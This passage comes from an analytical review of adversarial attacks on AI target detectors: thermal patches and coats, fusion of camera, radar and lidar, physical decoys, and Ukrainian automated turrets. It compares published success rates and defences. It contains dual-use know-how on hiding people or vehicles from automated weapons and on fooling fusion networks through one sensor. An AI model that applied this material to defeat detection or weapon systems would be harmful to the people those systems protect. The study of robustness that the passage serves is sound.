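| Coat, Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 8 people, 6,000 images, 3–7 m | 77–80% missed | 23–27% missed (random squares) |
| Foil pattern, Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 2–8 m indoors, plus two outdoor settings | 53–94% missed | None reported |

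### What a success rate counts

All of these results except the first are attack success rates, but the teams defined success differently. In the 2026 trials of the universal patch, Hu and colleagues counted only people whom the detector had found without the patch, and called the attack a success if the detector's score for that person fell below 0.5 with the patch. In the coat trials, Zhu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 and counted every person the detector missed, including those it would have missed without the coat. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3. A person who scores 0.6 therefore counts as hidden in the coat trials but as detected in the other two.

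The rates also depend on who runs the test. Chen and colleagues tried the 2023 insulating patch in their own computer tests and measured a success rate of 24 per cent, where its designers had reported 94. Their own pattern reached 81 per cent. Researchers promoting a new method have little reason to make an old one perform well, so 24 per cent may be too low. Still, the gap is so wide that a rate from one paper is a poor guide to the rate in another.

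Comparing a computed pattern with an uncomputed one avoids much of this trouble, because both are tested with the same detector, camera and threshold. Of the physical trials in the table, only those of the bulbs and the coat include such a comparison. The computer tests suggest that the benefit of computing the pattern depends on how much of the body the patches cover. With four medium-sized blocks, the computed HOTCOLD arrangement succeeded in 40 per cent of cases, against 24 per cent for random blocks that did not overlap. With five large blocks, both arrangements succeeded in 78 per cent. In the tests of blocks for several angles, computed placement succeeded in 49 per cent of cases and random placement in 45 per cent. Wei, Yu and Huang report 94 per cent for their single small patch and zero for patches of random shape and position.

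The larger designs hide much of the person's heat, so some of their success is ordinary concealment. The coat trials give the best evidence of an effect beyond concealment. Both coats carried the same number of insulating squares, but the computed layout roughly tripled the success rate.

### Patterns for an unknown detector

In most of these tests, the attacker computed the pattern on the same detector it was later tested against. An attacker who doesn't know the detector has to compute the pattern on a different one, which usually makes it much less effective. The coat that hid people from YOLOv9 in about 80 per cent of images hid them from YOLOv8 in 50 per cent and from DINO, a transformer-based detector, in 19 per cent. The last figure is lower than randomly placed squares achieved against YOLOv9. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop within the YOLO family, from 81 per cent against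 YOLOv5 to 24 per cent against YOLOv8.

Some published transfer rates overstate how well an attack works across detectors. In 2023 Hu and colleagues tested five other detectors only on pictures that had already fooled YOLOv3. These detectors missed the person in 20 to 59 per cent of the pictures, with DETR at the lowest rate. Since YOLOv3 had missed 49 per cent of people, YOLOv3 and DETR both failed in only about 10 per cent of all cases (0.49 × 0.20).

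Transformers were often harder to deceive. The universal patch computed on YOLOv3 fooled Faster R-CNN in 60 per cent of computer tests, but fooled DETR, a transformer, in only 14 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the patch breaks up the local outline of a warm body, and that transformers depend less on that outline because they use the whole picture. Transformers can still be deceived, however. A patch computed on one, Deformable-DETR, succeeded in 72 per cent of cases on a set of night-time pictures.

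Attackers can make a pattern transfer better to other detectors by computing it on several detectors at once, which favours weaknesses that the detectors share. Zhu and colleagues made a second coat this way, which raised the success rate from 19 to 57 per cent against DINO and from 50 to 68 per cent against YOLOv8. Detectors trained on similar public pictures probably share more weaknesses with one another than with a military detector trained on secret pictures, but none of these studies tested a military detector.

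### Vehicles and models that describe pictures

Wei, Yu and Huang also tried their insulating patch on a vehicle, using a detector for aerial images. The detector missed the vehicle in 696 of 750 video frames, or 93 per cent. The patch was small compared with the vehicle, so the detector probably didn't miss it only because part of it was covered. But one video is weak evidence about vehicles in general, and a military vehicle with a running engine has hot spots that change as it drives. Chen and colleagues say one purpose of their work is to help military equipment survive on the battlefield, but they tested their patch on pedestrians.

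Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can also be deceived. In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a disturbance that resembles turbulent warm air and applied it to infrared images taken from above. They computed it on one version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, and tested it on five. On average, it changed the model's first choice for the type of scene in 48.5 per cent of images, compared with 28 to 37 per cent for four earlier infrared methods.

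This success rate is not comparable with the rates for hiding people, because it counts any change in the label for the whole scene. The team also tested six models that answer in words. The models' accuracy in naming the scene fell by up to 38 per cent, and some became more confident. They described the disturbance as real thermal evidence, such as temperature gradients or rising air. An analyst who asks such a model to explain its answer could therefore get a detailed and convincing explanation of something that isn't there.

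### Defences and their costs

The most effective defence in most of these tests was adversarial training, in which the defender adds attacked pictures to the training set with the correct labels. The network then learns to recognise people despite odd cold patches. Other defences try to clean the picture by smoothing it, adding random noise or filling in suspicious areas. These are less effective, because a coarse pattern survives smoothing that would erase fine speckle. Against the 2023 insulating patch, smoothing lowered the attack's success rate from 94 to 86 per cent, and adversarial training lowered it to 65 per cent.

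A fair test of a defence lets the attacker respond to it, as the 2026 tests of the universal patch did. Adversarial training cut the patch's success rate from 86 to 28 per cent when the patch stayed the same. When the team recomputed the patch against the retrained detector, the rate rose to 37 per cent. The defence therefore remained mostly effective after one round of adaptation, though the attacker used a fairly short search. Hu and colleagues got a similar result with their blocks in 2023. Adversarial training reduced the success rate from 49 to 15 per cent, even with a new search, which needed nearly twice as many tries.

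The coat was harder to defend against. Zhu and colleagues tested nine defences against the same pattern on a computer, and the best, adversarial training, lowered the attack's success rate only from 86 to 75 per cent. They limited attacked pictures to a tenth of the training set. For a related defence, which trains on pictures with randomly placed patches, they report that using a larger share of patched pictures lowered precision on ordinary pictures by more than 10 per cent. A stronger defence may therefore make the detector miss more people who carry no patch.

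Strack and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on pictures with random patches and taught it to report the patches as a separate class. Training took no longer than usual, and average precision on ordinary pictures rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94. Under the HOTCOLD attack, average precision was 0.76, compared with 0.36 without this training. Random noise patches lowered the trained detector's precision to 0.81, nearly as far as HOTCOLD did, so most of its remaining errors probably occurred because the patches covered part of the body. Strack and colleagues conclude that infrared patches are "not as effective as previously believed".

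The tests used only simulated attacks, and the coat results suggest that a pattern spread over the whole body is harder to defend against than a few blocks. But training on random patches also exposes the network to a wider range of patterns. A network trained on one computed patch could fail against the next, as the AIM-9P did against unfamiliar flares.

### From pedestrians to weapons

These experiments leave out several problems that an attacker hiding from a weapon would face, starting with access to the detector. The black-box searches need the detector's scores, and the one for the 2023 blocks took about 470 tries on average against YOLOv3. A weapon in the field doesn't reveal its scores, so an attacker without a captured example or a leaked copy of the software has to rely on transfer from another detector. A software update can then undo the work, as the drop between YOLOv5 and YOLOv8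 suggests.

Range is harder to judge than it may seem. The coat's effect fell quickly beyond 8 metres, but the number of pixels matters more than the distance, and a weapon's camera usually has a longer lens. Five of the studies used only people more than 120 pixels tall in their computer tests. For the turret in the first chapter, whose pixels each cover 0.1 milliradian, a person 1.7 metres tall is that large at about 140 metres:

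1.7 m / (120 × 0.0001) = 142 m

At 500 metres the same person is 34 pixels tall, and a patch 5 centimetres wide covers one pixel, falling to a quarter of a pixel at 1 kilometre. The pattern then blurs and only its average remains. If a person is 10 °C warmer than the background, and patches at background temperature cover a third of the body, the blurred figure still looks about 6.7 °C warmer. A thermal camera can detect much smaller differences, so the turret's detection software would still report a warm object. It might not recognise the object as a person, but at that range it often can't anyway. Patches therefore matter most at close range, for example in the last seconds of a small drone's dive.

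Weather and equipment can also make a pattern less effective. Zhu and colleagues suggest that above about 30 °C the insulating squares become nearly as warm as the body, so the pattern fades. The camera's contrast adjustment can change the greys the attacker planned for. A weapon that also detects warm, moving objects without using a neural network would still detect the wearer.

The success rates are for single images, but a weapon processes dozens of images a second. A posture that hides someone in one frame usually hides them in the next, so the wearer of a patch may stay hidden for several seconds and then be visible for several more. If frames were independent, a patch that hid its wearer in 80 per cent of them would have a 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, chance of hiding them for 30 frames in a row. Once a tracker has a target, it can also follow it through short gaps in detection.

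The firing rule can also help the wearer. Suppose the turret fires only after five detections in a row, to avoid shooting at something that briefly resembled a person. If the chance of detection in each frame is 20 per cent, and frames are again treated as independent, any given run of five frames satisfies the rule with a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent. A rule that protects farmers from false alarms therefore makes even a mediocre patch far more effective. The patch studies did not measure how long a tracker keeps following a wearer or how often a complete weapon would fire, and the weapon's designer would need both figures.

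The pedestrian patches described here also cause only missed targets. They do not make a detector label a civilian as a soldier, which would be the more dangerous error in a weapon. People can also evade a detector without a computed pattern, as US Marines did in a test, described in a later chapter, of a detector built for DARPA, the American defence research agency.

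## Does adding more sensors solve the problem?

A countermeasure that works against one sensor often fails against another. Chaff, a cloud of thin fibres that reflect radar, can give an echo as strong as a tank's. But the cloud stops moving almost as soon as it leaves the launcher, so a radar that measures speed can distinguish it from a moving tank, and a thermal camera may show no warm vehicle there. Sensor fusion uses such differences by combining the readings of several sensors into one result. US Army Materiel Command recommended in 1992 that weapons check targets on several features at once, because a decoy that has to match them all costs more to make.

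### Three ways to combine sensors

In early fusion, the software merges the raw data before it looks for objects, for example by adding a thermal image as a fourth channel to the red, green and blue of a colour image. In feature-level fusion, a separate part of the network extracts features, such as outlines and textures, from each sensor's data, and a later part merges them. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their detections, for example by checking whether their bounding boxes overlap.

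*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, notes that early fusion needs a lot of computing power and precisely aligned sensors. Late fusion is more modular, but an opponent can defeat it by deceiving each sensor separately. Late fusion also lets the designer choose the rule for settling disagreements between sensors. In the other two methods, the network learns from its training pictures how much weight to give each sensor, and the designer may not know what it has learned.

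### What a second sensor buys

Suppose the turret from the first chapter has a thermal camera and a radar, and an opponent deceives each of them 30 per cent of the time, independently of the other. If the turret fires only when both report a target, a decoy has to deceive both:

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

A man who wants to hide, however, now has to deceive only one of them. He fails only if both detect him, so he succeeds in

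1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

of cases. If one report is enough to fire, the figures swap, and decoys succeed 51 per cent of the time and hiding 9 per cent. With one sensor, both figures would be 30 per cent, so the second sensor reduces one error and increases the other. A third sensor and a majority vote would bring both down to 21.6 per cent, a modest gain for the price of two extra sensors.

These figures assume that deceiving one sensor makes it no easier to deceive the other. If a deception tends to work on both or on neither, the chance that it deceives both is

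p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance for each sensor and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent deceptions and 1 for deceptions that always succeed or fail together.

| Firing rule | Deception | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | Decoy succeeds | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Both must agree | Hiding succeeds | 51% | 40.5% | 30% |
| One report is enough | Decoy succeeds | 51% | 40.5% | 30% |
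| One report is enough | Hiding succeeds | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |

As the correlation rises, every figure moves towards 30 per cent, and the second sensor stops making any difference. US Army Materiel Command points out that a countermeasure that hides a vehicle in one band may make it easier to detect in another, so the correlation can also be negative. Designers should therefore pair sensors with opposite weaknesses, while an opponent looks for a single object that deceives both.

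### One object, two bands

Some of the correlation between visible and infrared images is natural. According to *CDUPatch* (2025), surfaces of different colours absorb different amounts of heat, so a pattern of colours also appears as a pattern of temperatures. The paper uses this link to compute one patch for use against both visible and infrared detectors. The link presumably weakens at night, when there is no sunlight to absorb.

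An older design, a patch, relied on shape, which both visible-light and infrared cameras can register. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported success rates of 73 and 69 per cent, and a longer version of the work, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, reported over 80 per cent. But when Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tested the patch over a wider range of angles and distances, it succeeded only 21 to 33 per cent of the time (*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, 2026).

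Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tested clothing they had developed, which carries a visible pattern and a thermal pattern side by side. Five volunteers wore it indoors and outdoors, 2 to 15 metres from a pair of cameras, and the team took 5,220 pairs of pictures. The table gives the share of people that each detector missed.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
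| Early fusion | 15% | 16% | 74% |
| Feature-level fusion | 20% | 22% | 77% |
| Late fusion | 15% | 15% | 79% |
| Visible camera alone | 9% | 9% | 61% |
| Thermal camera alone | 12% | 10% | 64% |

The random pattern had almost no effect, so the computed pattern did more than cover the wearer. The detectors that combined both cameras missed the wearer more often than either single-camera detector. They also missed more people in ordinary clothes, so part of the gap may be due to weaker networks. Running the two single-camera detectors side by side and accepting a report from either would probably have missed the wearer less often than any of the three fusion networks. The wearer would have escaped both detectors in 39 per cent of cases (0.61 × 0.64) if their errors were independent, and in 61 per cent if the errors coincided as much as possible.

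An opponent who doesn't know the fusion method is at a disadvantage if the pattern is computed for only one method. In computer tests, a pattern computed on the early-fusion detector hid the wearer from the feature-level detector in 99 per cent of cases, from the late-fusion detector in 11 per cent, and from the single-camera detectors in 1 per cent. When the team computed a pattern on all of these detectors at once, it succeeded in 76 to 99 per cent of cases against four sets of detectors not used in the computation. These tests probably overstate the danger, since the clothing's average success rate fell from 99.6 per cent on the computer to 71 per cent with real clothes.

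### Networks that rely on one sensor

An opponent may not need to deceive both sensors if the network relies mainly on one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) used recorded road scenes to test five networks that combine a camera with radar, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. Strong simulated motion blur in the camera picture cut the average precision of both object detectors by 25 per cent, although the radar data were intact. One of the distance networks made errors five times as large as before.

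Disturbing the radar had far less effect. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points reduced the object detectors' precision by less than 3 per cent, and no radar disturbance reduced it by more than 8 per cent. These small losses mean that the radar contributes little, although they can look like robustness. Such networks commonly use the camera picture to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a car, the software therefore discards the radar points from that car.

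The thermal weaknesses found by Bhupathiraju and colleagues had a similar effect on two networks that combine thermal and colour pictures. In the hot-lamp test, the team altered only the thermal pictures, so pedestrians visible in the colour pictures stayed visible there. The study's summary figure for fusion networks is a 45 per cent loss, but the two networks differed widely. Both started with pedestrian scores of at least 0.94, and the early-fusion network's score fell by 0.80 while the feature-level network's fell by 0.31.

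The order reversed for false pedestrians. Ghost images from the lens deceived the feature-level network in up to 98 per cent of pictures and the early-fusion network in up to 91 per cent. The team suggests that the feature-level network gives more weight to thermal features because its designers expected colour pictures to fail in poor light. If a network is designed to rely on the thermal camera at night, an opponent can therefore work out which sensor to attack.

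Researchers have fooled fusion networks, which combine camera and lidar data, by altering the data from either sensor alone. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, made objects disappear or appear by altering only the camera image. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) also attacks fusion networks through the camera, even though these networks depend more on lidar. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hid a car from a fusion network by adding false lidar points above the car and leaving the image unchanged.

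### Where fusion helped

Fusion can still be better than a single sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that networks using both a camera and lidar were more accurate than networks using only one of them, and withstood attacks on one sensor better. Training the fusion networks on attacks against one sensor, which was meant to strengthen them further, made them more vulnerable to attacks on the other and often to attacks on the same sensor too. Training on attacks against both helped only slightly.

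Bhupathiraju and colleagues also found some benefit from combining sensors. The false pedestrians left behind by faulty calibration deceived the two fusion networks in at most 56 and 70 per cent of pictures, compared with more than 90 per cent for networks that used thermal pictures alone.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence on both sides. The researchers simulated an attacker who sends false laser returns into a car's lidar to make it detect a vehicle that isn't there. The attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against some systems that also used a camera, because the camera showed no vehicle at that spot.

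The team then placed the false returns in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. A single camera measures direction well but not distance, so its image was consistent with the false position. The attack worked against all eight systems tested, three with lidar alone and five with lidar and a camera, and required no knowledge of their software. A gun that relied on such a system might miss a correctly identified target because it would aim for the wrong distance.

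These results are compatible because a second sensor protects against a deception only if it measures the property that the deception falsifies and the software gives enough weight to its conflicting reading. Researchers seldom test whether either condition holds. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 16 proposed sensor fusion as a defence, often without trying it, and only 6 attacked the fusion stage. Nearly all of this work concerns cars. The same two conditions apply to weapons, but the percentages don't carry over because weapons may combine their sensors differently.

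### Decoys for several bands

Decoy makers have responded to fusion by copying more signatures. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, describes an inflatable copy of a rocket launcher that imitates the original's heat and radar echo. Other decoys drive themselves, so they also move like real vehicles. As early as 1987, a decoy built for several bands deceived a helicopter pilot from 200 metres away in a NATO exercise.

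Each added band makes deception harder. A decoy that gives off heat needs energy for as long as it stands in the field, and it often fails to copy how a real vehicle's heat changes as it drives and cools. Microphones on the ground can also detect that engine noise is missing. On clothing, the visible and thermal patterns must share the surface, so each spot on the garment made by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues serves only one of them. An earlier design put one layer over the other, but the upper layer blocked 30 per cent of the light and dimmed the printed pattern beneath.

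Robitaille prices conventional decoys at €30,000 to €150,000 and repeats a rule of thumb that a decoy must cost less than the equipment it imitates. Suppose, for illustration, that the cheapest decoy copies only a vehicle's appearance and the most expensive also copies its heat and radar echo. The expensive one then has to attract five times as many shots to be equally good value, which it probably won't do against a weapon with only a daylight camera. But if the weapon attacks only when a camera and a radar both detect a target, the cheap decoy may attract almost no shots, making the expensive one the better buy. By this reckoning, the extra sensor makes deception five times as expensive, but deception is still worthwhile if a €150,000 decoy protects a rocket launcher worth millions.

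### Checks on motion, shape and time

A weapon can also compare sensor data with how real objects behave, and some of these checks use geometry. A solid object blocks a lidar's beam, so if many laser returns come from behind a supposed car, the car is probably false. Software can also look for the shadow a real car leaves, a region behind it with few or no returns. Hallyburton and colleagues also evaded existing defences of this kind by placing false returns in line with a real car.

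Other checks compare images over time. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, suggest treating a sudden change in an object's identity, or a disagreement between the visible and thermal cameras, as a warning sign. Checking for sudden changes works well against a deception that flickers or jumps, but a physical decoy is a real object and looks consistent from one image to the next. Checking for motion doesn't expose a decoy of a parked tank either, because a real parked tank would also be still.

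An opponent who controls a false signal can also keep it consistent over time. Hallyburton and colleagues moved their false returns smoothly over successive frames and misled the tracking software of a complete self-driving system in simulation. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists an attack in which a single object deceives camera, lidar and radar together. Another attack it lists disturbs the timing between the sensors, so that the software combines data from different moments.

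### What fusion costs the defender

A delay between sensors can cause problems even without an attack. Suppose a drone half a metre wide crosses the turret's view at 20 metres per second, 500 metres away, and the thermal image is a tenth of a second older than the daylight one. The drone is 10 pixels wide but has moved 2 metres, or 40 pixels, between the two images. The detection boxes from the two sensors don't overlap, so late fusion treats the drone as two objects, each reported by only one sensor, and a turret that requires both sensors to detect the same object doesn't fire.

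Extra sensors also add weight and price. In an American programme for attacking military AI, for example, the ground test vehicle carries colour cameras and lidar, while the drone has only a colour camera and a thermal camera, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Each missile or small drone that destroys itself on impact also destroys its sensors. US Army Materiel Command remarked that seekers with a single infrared band would be extremely popular for their simplicity if decoys did not exist. It added that software checks also have drawbacks, because developers have to test the weapon again and the checks take up time during an attack.

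The hardest drawback to reduce is disagreement between sensors. When the thermal camera detects a person and the daylight camera detects nothing, the cause may be a decoy, but it may also be nightfall, fog or a dirty lens. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the software estimate how reliable each sensor currently is and rely less on a failing one. This keeps the weapon working in the dark, but an opponent who can make a sensor look faulty can then cause the software to discount it. If the turret instead holds fire whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can approach it safely by dazzling one camera.

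## What has deception done to automated weapons in war?

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratories, computer tests and staged trials. Evidence from war involves opponents who are trying to see through the deception, but it is much harder to interpret. When a weapon attacks a dummy, the dummy may have deceived a person, a fixed rule such as a threshold for echo strength, or a trained model such as a neural network. Even the crews often cannot tell which. Armies also tend to publicize their successful deceptions and avoid admitting when they were deceived.

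### Recorded trucks and plastic bridges

From 1967 until the early 1970s, the United States ran an automated sensor network called Igloo White along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its troops in the south. Aircraft dropped thousands of sensors that picked up engine noise, vibrations in the ground or chemical traces of people. Computers at a base in Thailand calculated each convoy's direction and speed from the signals, and the base sent the coordinates to bombers. Edwards (1996), in *The Closed World*, a history of computers in the Cold War, writes that in most cases no American saw the target. He also writes that the people on the trail learned to draw bombs onto empty forest with bags of urine and tape recordings of trucks.

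These tricks exploited a fixed rule. A microphone with a threshold reacts to a good recording as it does to an engine, and the analysts had little else to go on. It is harder to tell how much the tricks achieved. Edwards quotes a Senate subcommittee report that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in a year than the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. But crews who count wrecks from the air, at night and over forest, will overcount even if nobody deceives them. A proper estimate would need both sides' records of where the bombs fell and where the recorders stood.

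During NATO's 78 days of bombing in 1999, Yugoslav troops in Kosovo put out dummy tanks, guns made of logs on old truck wheels, and a false bridge of plastic sheeting a few hundred metres from a real one. In Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, Barry and Thomas (2000) reported on an unpublished assessment by US Air Force investigators who had searched the battlefield. The investigators found 14 destroyed tanks, compared with the roughly 120 claimed by the American military, and evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes NATO had listed as confirmed. NATO's official count was 93 tanks, but it also accepted evidence from the air, such as cockpit video.

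Decoys do not account for all the missing wrecks, since Yugoslav crews could tow damaged tanks away and several pilots could report the same tank. The decoys that did work deceived pilots, who mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid missiles. The pilots chose targets by eye and through cameras and directed the bombs to them. Kosovo is therefore good evidence that cheap dummies can mislead a modern air force, but it has little bearing on software that selects targets.

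### Gerbera and Parodiya

Russia uses decoys against Ukraine on a far larger scale. According to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), since 2024 it has sent unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, along with its armed Shahed and Geran drones. Maurin served in a command post during the fighting at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and then founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has first-hand experience of the subject and a commercial interest in it.

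Both drones carry a Luneburg lens, a ball whose material slows radar waves more the closer they pass to its centre. Waves from one direction therefore meet at a point on the far side, where a metal surface sends them back the way they came. A plain metal ball scatters the waves in all directions, and only a little returns to the radar. For an ideal lens that is large compared with the wavelength,

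echo of the lens / echo of a metal ball of the same size = (circumference / wavelength)²

A lens with a circumference of 20 wavelengths thus returns an echo 400 times as strong as the ball does. With such a lens, a light foam drone can give a radar echo close to that of an armed drone. If it also flies at a similar speed on a similar route, there is little else in the radar data to tell the two apart. The lens changes what the radar measures, which misleads whichever person or fixed rule acts on that measurement, so the deception doesn't require a neural network to misread anything.

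Maurin repeats media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in Russian attacks, but the news report he links to about decoys gives a figure of about 40 per cent, from Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, Russia launched 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026. If that total includes decoys and either share held throughout, Russia launched roughly 25,000 to 32,000 decoys in that period.

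Maurin and UNITED24 Media also give prices for the weapons on both sides:

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Gerbera or Parodiya decoy | Under $10,000 |
| Russian jet-powered attack drone | $100,000–200,000 |
| Western interceptor missile | Several hundred thousand to several million dollars |
| Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 |
| Sky Sentinel, an automated gun turret | $150,000, reusable |

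A $500,000 missile fired at a $10,000 Russian decoy costs 50 times as much as its target, while a Sting interceptor costs a quarter as much as the decoy. Maurin thinks Ukraine developed cheap interceptors because missiles cost so much more than the decoys, and adds that a Ukrainian manufacturer, OM Defence System, now makes a long-range decoy called Spectr to exhaust Russian air defences in the same way.

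These prices show what a decoy could cost the defender, but not how often Ukrainian crews have fired an expensive missile at one. Russia has kept building decoys for two years and Ukraine has copied the idea, which is indirect evidence that they work. Ukraine's cheap interceptors are weaker evidence, because it would want them against armed drones anyway.

The decoys can work without fooling anyone. A crew that correctly judges a drone to be probably a Gerbera may still shoot it down, because a wrong guess could kill people or destroy a power station. The decoy has then used up an interceptor even though the crew did not misread the evidence. The deceptions in the previous chapters, by contrast, succeed only if the detector gets something wrong.

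### Automated turrets over Kyiv

Self-aiming machine guns are another cheap defense against mass attacks. The best-known Ukrainian model, Sky Sentinel, carries a heavy machine gun such as the 12.7 mm M2 Browning and can rotate 360 degrees. According to UNITED24 Media, radar detects an approaching object, the turret's optical system finds it, and software tracks it and aims ahead of it, allowing for air resistance. The system must also distinguish birds from drones. The developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets.

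Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve officer who works in the defence industry, describes the same combination of radar and machine vision in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). The gun fires a burst timed so that the drone flies into it. (A machine gun fires solid bullets, so the "cloud" is presumably the spread of the burst.)

Fast targets make the aim very sensitive to errors in the sensor data. Ukraine's defence ministry is preparing for new Russian drones that fly at about 800 km/h, according to Lrytas' *Žaidimas keičiasi* (2026), a Lithuanian report. If a bullet takes 1.5 seconds to reach such a drone, the drone travels 333 metres in that time, so a 5 per cent error in its measured speed would put the burst about 17 metres off. No gunner could make this calculation by eye, which is a good reason to automate the aiming, but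 an automated gun depends entirely on its sensor data.

It is less clear who fires. UNITED24 Media writes that the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret aims. The operator might have to approve each burst or might only be able to stop the gun, and Sky Sentinel would be an autonomous weapon only in the second case. After a Russian attack with 729 missiles and drones, the regional official Mykola Kalashnyk credited "our newest automated remote-controlled turrets" with some of the kills, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys newest automated remote-controlled turrets in Kyiv Oblast*. "Remote-controlled" suggests that a person fires, but Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* mentions automated engagement as well as automated recognition, and reports Ihnat's view that machine vision reduces human error.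 Different turrets may also work differently.

The turrets are a last line of defence. Khrapchynskyi told NV that they stand close to important infrastructure and fire at drones on their final approach, when they fly low and sometimes slow down. Ihnat stressed the turrets' short range, and the military analyst Ivan Stupak calls them a weapon of last hope in 24 Канал's *Турелі* (2026). Officials have warned Kyiv residents to stay away from windows while the turrets fire. Khrapchynskyi attributes the danger to falling wreckage and insists that the guns shoot only into the air. But bullets that miss still fall to the ground, so a false target is more dangerous over a city than over open fields.

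### Twelve turrets or hundreds

On 4 October 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that at least 12 of these turrets were in place in Kyiv and that eight more would follow in the surrounding region. UNITED24 (2026), the state's fundraising platform, said its donors had paid for them. CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (2026) described the 12 as the turrets that Ukraine had installed, which readers could easily mistake for a national total. On 12 October, the Ukrainian site Texty, in *Україна масштабує боротьбу з реактивними дронами* (2026), quoted Defence Minister Yevhenii Khmara as saying that the armed forces had hundreds of large-calibre turrets to use against jet drones.

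Most of the difference is probably because Zelenskyy was counting turrets in Kyiv, while Khmara was counting those of the whole armed forces. Ukraine was using such turrets well before October. UNITED24 Media published a video in April of a Sky Sentinel shooting down drones, and Lrytas reports that air defence units in the Sumy region received a batch in August.

The two men may also have meant different things by "turret". Khmara spoke of large-calibre turrets without saying how many were automated, and the Ukrainian word *турель* can also mean a gun mount that a soldier aims by hand. Lrytas nevertheless reported hundreds of autonomous machine guns in its headline. The evidence supports a dozen or so automated turrets in Kyiv and more elsewhere, but the total is unknown.

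### Sixty targets

The claimed results should be read with similar care. Ukraine lets companies form their own air defence groups under Air Force command. *Приватна ППО в Україні* ("Private air defence in Ukraine"; Бережна, 2026) reported on 14 October that, according to the defence ministry, these groups had destroyed more than 60 air targets, mainly with interceptor drones and automated turrets. Ukrinform's *Приватна ППО знищила вже понад 60 цілей за допомогою автоматизованих турелей* reported on 29 October that the ministry credited automated turrets alone with destroying more than 60 targets in the same project.

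The turrets alone may have passed 60 in those two weeks, but it seems at least as likely that someone at the ministry reused the old figure and left out any mention of the interceptor drones. Until the ministry publishes separate counts, the earlier version is safer to use, though it doesn't give how many of the 60 the turrets hit.

The ministry also said that turrets had destroyed dozens of drones over Kyiv in a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv* (2026). The figure of 63,000 drones in nine months averages 7,000 a month across the country, so the turrets over Kyiv accounted for roughly 1 per cent or less. Turrets may matter more against jet drones, which are harder to stop. According to Katola's *From laser to F-16 cannon* (2026), Khmara put Ukraine's success against ordinary Shaheds at over 90 per cent, whereas a third of the jet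 drones got through in October.

All the claims about the turrets' results come from Ukrainian officials or from organisations that promote the turrets. Ihnat told reporters that he had at first doubted the turrets could cope with jet drones, but that their use in combat had convinced him. His account is some evidence, though part of his job is to convince the public. Nobody can calculate a hit rate without knowing how many drones the turrets fired at and missed.

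The figures also don't measure how well the turrets resist deception. The ministry counts "targets", and some of these may have been Gerberas. Shooting one down would count as a success for the turret, even though the decoy had drawn fire as intended. This wastes much less than firing a missile would, because a burst of bullets is cheap and the gun can fire again.

### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers parked with car tyres laid across their wings. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models trained to recognise aircraft from above have difficulty when there are tyres on the wings. If that was the reason for the tyres, they were meant to fool target-recognition software, possibly in the seeker of a cruise missile that compares the scene below with stored images. But Moore was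 describing how such models behave in general, not a case in which a missile had missed a bomber.

In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones smuggled close to them in lorries. Footage shows tyres on some of the bombers that the drones hit. Pilots steered the drones by video, and the service says software was ready to take over if the connection failed. The footage therefore shows that tyres do not stop a person from recognising a bomber, but it does not prove them useless against software.

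The videos of soldiers under thermal cloaks have the same limitation, because human crews were watching the drones' video. A cloak that hides someone from a tired pilot may fail against software that checks every frame, and the reverse can happen too.

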